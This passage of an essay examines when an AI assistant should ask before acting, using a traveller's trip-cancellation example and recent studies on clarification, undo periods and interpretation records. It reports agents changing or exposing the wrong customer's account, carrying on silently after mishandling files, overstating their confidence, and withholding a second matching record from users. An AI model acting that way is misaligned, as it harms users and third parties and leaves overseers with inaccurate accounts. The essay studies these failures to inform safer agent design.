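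The burden of asking varies, however. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task takes time the person could have spent helping with another. An agent can avoid this by looking for the answer itself. The traveller's assistant could search her inbox before it interrupts her. If it still has to ask, it can do other work while it waits.

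### Horvitz's two thresholds

The rule adapts an approach from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), which described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings it mentioned. For each message, LookOut estimated the chance that the user wanted help. It then acted, asked the user or did nothing, depending on which option had the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances.

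Let g be the chance that the user wants the appointment. With some made-up values between 0 and 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Option | Value if wanted | Value if unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | g |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.4g |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4g |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if g is below 0.125, ask if it is between 0.125 and about 0.83, and act if it is higher. If an easy way to delete unwanted appointments raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.4, the threshold for acting falls from about 0.83 to 0.5, so LookOut asks less often.

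In the rule above, p corresponds to 1 − g, and the bracketed amount splits the harm of an unwanted action into the loss, the chance of a challenge and the repair. Horvitz's account includes the option of doing nothing, which the rule leaves out. LookOut also used this option when a user ignored its question. It waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models, which ask a question only if the expected gain outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also considers that the user may correct the agent afterwards. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean. REVOIR then simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and chooses to ask or act,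 whichever looks better given the drawbacks of each.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. When this simulated user could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. The rule predicts this result, because the user can fully repair a wrong answer with one sentence. A cancelled flight is a much harder case, and they haven't yet tested the method with real users.

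Giving an ordinary agent more time to reason didn't have this effect. Agents generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, and they seemed to spend the extra effort composing an answer instead of considering whether to ask.

### What the rule leaves out

The assistant has to estimate p itself, and it may be badly wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three consistently overstated the agents' success rates. Suppose the traveller's assistant estimates that it misreads 3 requests in 1,000, but it actually misreads 100. The right side of the rule falls from €24.80 to €0.74, so the assistant cancels the flight without asking. The confidence scores in the paper were still useful for ranking tasks from more to less certain. A designer could therefore calculate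 p from how often the assistant has been wrong at each level of confidence.

An agent's estimate also depends on what its tools show. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel a named passenger's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search returned one reservation but reported a total of two, the newest Claude and GPT models in the study always looked up the second and never cancelled without asking. If the search returned one and didn't mention the other, they had no reason to doubt that they had the right passenger, and they cancelled the reservation in 93% to 100% of runs.

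The same study shows how the rule can miss harm to third parties. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the shop's search returned the second customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The earlier agents also revealed some of the second customer's data in more than 90% of conversations. The customer making the request might lose little, so L would be small if the agent counted only the principal's loss. The second customer had no chance to refuse and might never find out what the agent had done.

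In this case, changing the search tool was the better remedy. When the tool required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, no agent changed or revealed the wrong account, and agents completed about as many tasks as when there was only one such customer. This result depended on users knowing their street and telling the truth, and a real shop would also have to verify their identity.

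The rule doesn't account for dignity either. Someone may want to choose which letters of condolence to answer, even if an assistant would choose the same ones and nobody would lose money. A designer could add an amount to L for this, but the amount would be arbitrary. The rule also treats a challenge only as a cost that sometimes recovers a loss, and gives no value to being heard.

### Why neither can replace the other

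Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, people keep the right to contest an automated decision even if they explicitly consented to it. For example, Aisha might agree to let software assess her mortgage application before she learns that the bank has an outdated figure for her debts, which could make the decision wrong. A right to contest can't replace consent either, because contesting a decision doesn't always reverse its effects. It won't recover a fare that an airline is entitled to keep, for instance.

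Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, make a mathematical version of this argument. An assistant handles T requests from one user, whose preferences change at most K times. A share γ of the requests is ambiguous, meaning that even the assistant's best guess has a substantial chance of being wrong. They prove three things:

- If the assistant never asks, its expected number of errors grows in proportion to γT, because it has to guess on every ambiguous request.
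- If it never receives corrections, its errors grow in proportion to T once preferences have changed, because it confidently applies the old ones and sees no reason to ask.
- If it asks up to n questions about each ambiguous request, each dividing the possible meanings evenly into m groups, and also learns from the first mistake after each change, its errors grow no faster than K + γT/mⁿ.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous and preferences change three times. With two questions that have four possible answers each, the last formula gives 3 + 200/16, or about 16 errors.

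The traveller's case could involve both kinds of error. If the assistant has no information about her attitude to conferences, it can ask her before acting. But perhaps she used to watch them by video and has only recently started giving talks. If the assistant relies on her old habit, it may cancel the Lisbon trip with high confidence and without asking, and then only her complaint can correct the mistake.

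The proof relies on her noticing the mistake and reporting it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that mishandled files or could have done so. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered this, later in 10%, and never in 8%. The share who never notice is probably higher in ordinary use, because people rarely report harm they haven't seen. When neither the assistant nor the user sees a misreading, nobody can refuse the action beforehand or challenge it afterwards.

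### Keeping a record of the interpretation

An interpretation record gives the user a chance to find such a misreading. For the traveller, it might read: "You asked me to cancel trips you don't need. I assumed this includes conferences with a video link. I cancelled Lisbon, and you lost €420." It should also list the trips that the assistant kept and the facts it relied on. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied people supervising web-browsing agents and showed them a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants liked clarifying questions during a task, but the researchers expected that a question about every decision would overburden them. A list can cover the assumptions that don't justify an interruption.

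The assistant has to write the record when it acts. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that saved copies of an agent's state aren't generally enough to reconstruct its reasons later. The traveller also needs a version she can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build an interface where users can inspect what an agent did for them, alongside technical logs that include rejected plans.

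Some payment systems already keep records of this kind. The Agentic Payment Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. In the version that AP2's *core concepts* describes, a user who wouldn't be present for a purchase signed a mandate containing the agent's understanding of the request and an expiry time, so the user could check that understanding before the agent bought anything. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. The protocol doesn't specify how to resolve disputes, so a user with strong evidence could still have nowhere to take a complaint.

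Keeping a record takes so little effort that the assistant can do it for every action with an outside effect. But a record doesn't prevent any loss by itself, and a user who receives 40 a day will stop reading them. The assistant should therefore put first the assumptions that are unusual or would do the most harm if wrong.

### Notice with a delay

An assistant can also announce what it will do and then wait. "I'll cancel Lisbon tomorrow at noon unless you tell me not to" gives the traveller time to object, and the assistant still cancels the duplicate Hamburg ticket if she says nothing. Her silence wouldn't count as consent by the GDPR's standard.

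Relying on her silence lets more misreadings through. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she reads the notice in time, and the same 80% chance that she then spots a misreading. She would catch 48% of misreadings, compared with 80% if she always read the notice in time.

| Approach | Expected cost for the flight |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.1 × €310 = €31.00 |
| Give notice and wait a day | 0.1 × 0.52 × €310 = €16.12 |
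| Ask and wait for an answer | €1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × €310 = €7.20 |

Asking the traveller beforehand is better for a non-refundable flight, even if reading a notice takes her no effort. A delay is more useful for moderate losses, if the person usually reads messages in time and waiting does little harm. The assistant could also send the notice to third parties, such as the traveller's friend.

A delay would also help the driver, who could explain the closed road before he lost any income. The company would object that a real fraudster could use the extra day to steal more, but it might limit that risk by withholding only the disputed fares while it waits.

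### Undo periods

If an assistant can reverse an action completely, it has much less reason to ask first. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, each with a suggested policy. The examples here apply these classes to the traveller's assistant.

| Class | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act | Reading her bookings |
| Restorable: the assistant can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Moving an email to another folder |
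| Compensable: a further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget she has approved | Cancelling a room she can rebook for a €10 fee |
| Hard to recover: repair needs another person or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Cancelling a ticket that only airline staff can reinstate |
| Irreversible | Never act autonomously | Sending her private diary to a stranger |

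An action counts as restorable only if the earlier state is on record, the user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, emailing a diary to a stranger is not restorable once the stranger has read it, because deleting the email would not make them forget it.

Restoring the earlier state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the later edit every time. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits had changed the same line.

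Classifying actions is difficult. Sufi reviewed 148 software tools with an AI's help and agreed with the draft classification of only 75. A designer should therefore test whether an action can really be reversed before letting the assistant take it without asking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Even when repair is possible, people may disagree about what it should involve. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between ways of recovering from an agent's mistake for *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), and found that preferences depended on the context.

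An undo button may make people less careful. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users could have weaker incentives to monitor their agents. Under the rule, a button that doubled r from 0.5 to 1 but halved d would leave the expected repair unchanged.

Agents may become less careful too. When Zhao and colleagues made actions reversible for 13 earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. Twelve acted even though the search reported a second matching record, and 11 of those told the user about the second record in at most half of the runs where this happened. The software around the agent should therefore notify the user automatically. Microsoft's *Pattern 9C*, a design guide for AI products, likewise pairs a way to undo an automatic change with a message that the change happened.

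The undo period also has to last long enough for people to discover the mistake. An hour is plenty for a misfiled email that the user is looking for, but the traveller might not look at her Lisbon booking for weeks.

Zhong and colleagues avoid a fixed deadline when an agent changes files. Their system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 11 tests where a routine command secretly damaged files, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 ordinary tasks, users had to respond 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without the system. But holding back changes can't undo the reading of a password, so YoloFS asks before it allows access to sensitive files. It also couldn't hold back a flight cancellation unless the airline offered provisional cancellations.

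### Standing permission with later review

People who delegate many similar small tasks may prefer to set limits once and check the results later. The traveller could let her assistant cancel duplicate train tickets worth up to €50 each, for the rest of the month. In one AP2 mode, the user approves limits in advance and the agent makes a purchase within them. The seller and the payment companies check the purchase against those limits, and AP2 recommends that the permission expire as soon as practical.

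The limits should describe actions that someone can check. "Duplicate tickets up to €50" is specific enough, but "trips I don't need" would leave the original interpretation problem in place. Even clear limits can't capture everything a user wants. For example, a second ticket to Hamburg might be for a colleague. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants described agents that stayed inside the workspace they had been given and still did more than expected.

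The later review is meant to catch these cases, so it has to happen while they can still be corrected. If the train company refunds mistaken cancellations for 48 hours and the assistant sends its summary on Sundays, a mistake made on Monday can no longer be refunded by the time the traveller reads about it. The assistant should send the summary at least daily, or the permission should cover only tickets that she could still get refunded on Sunday.
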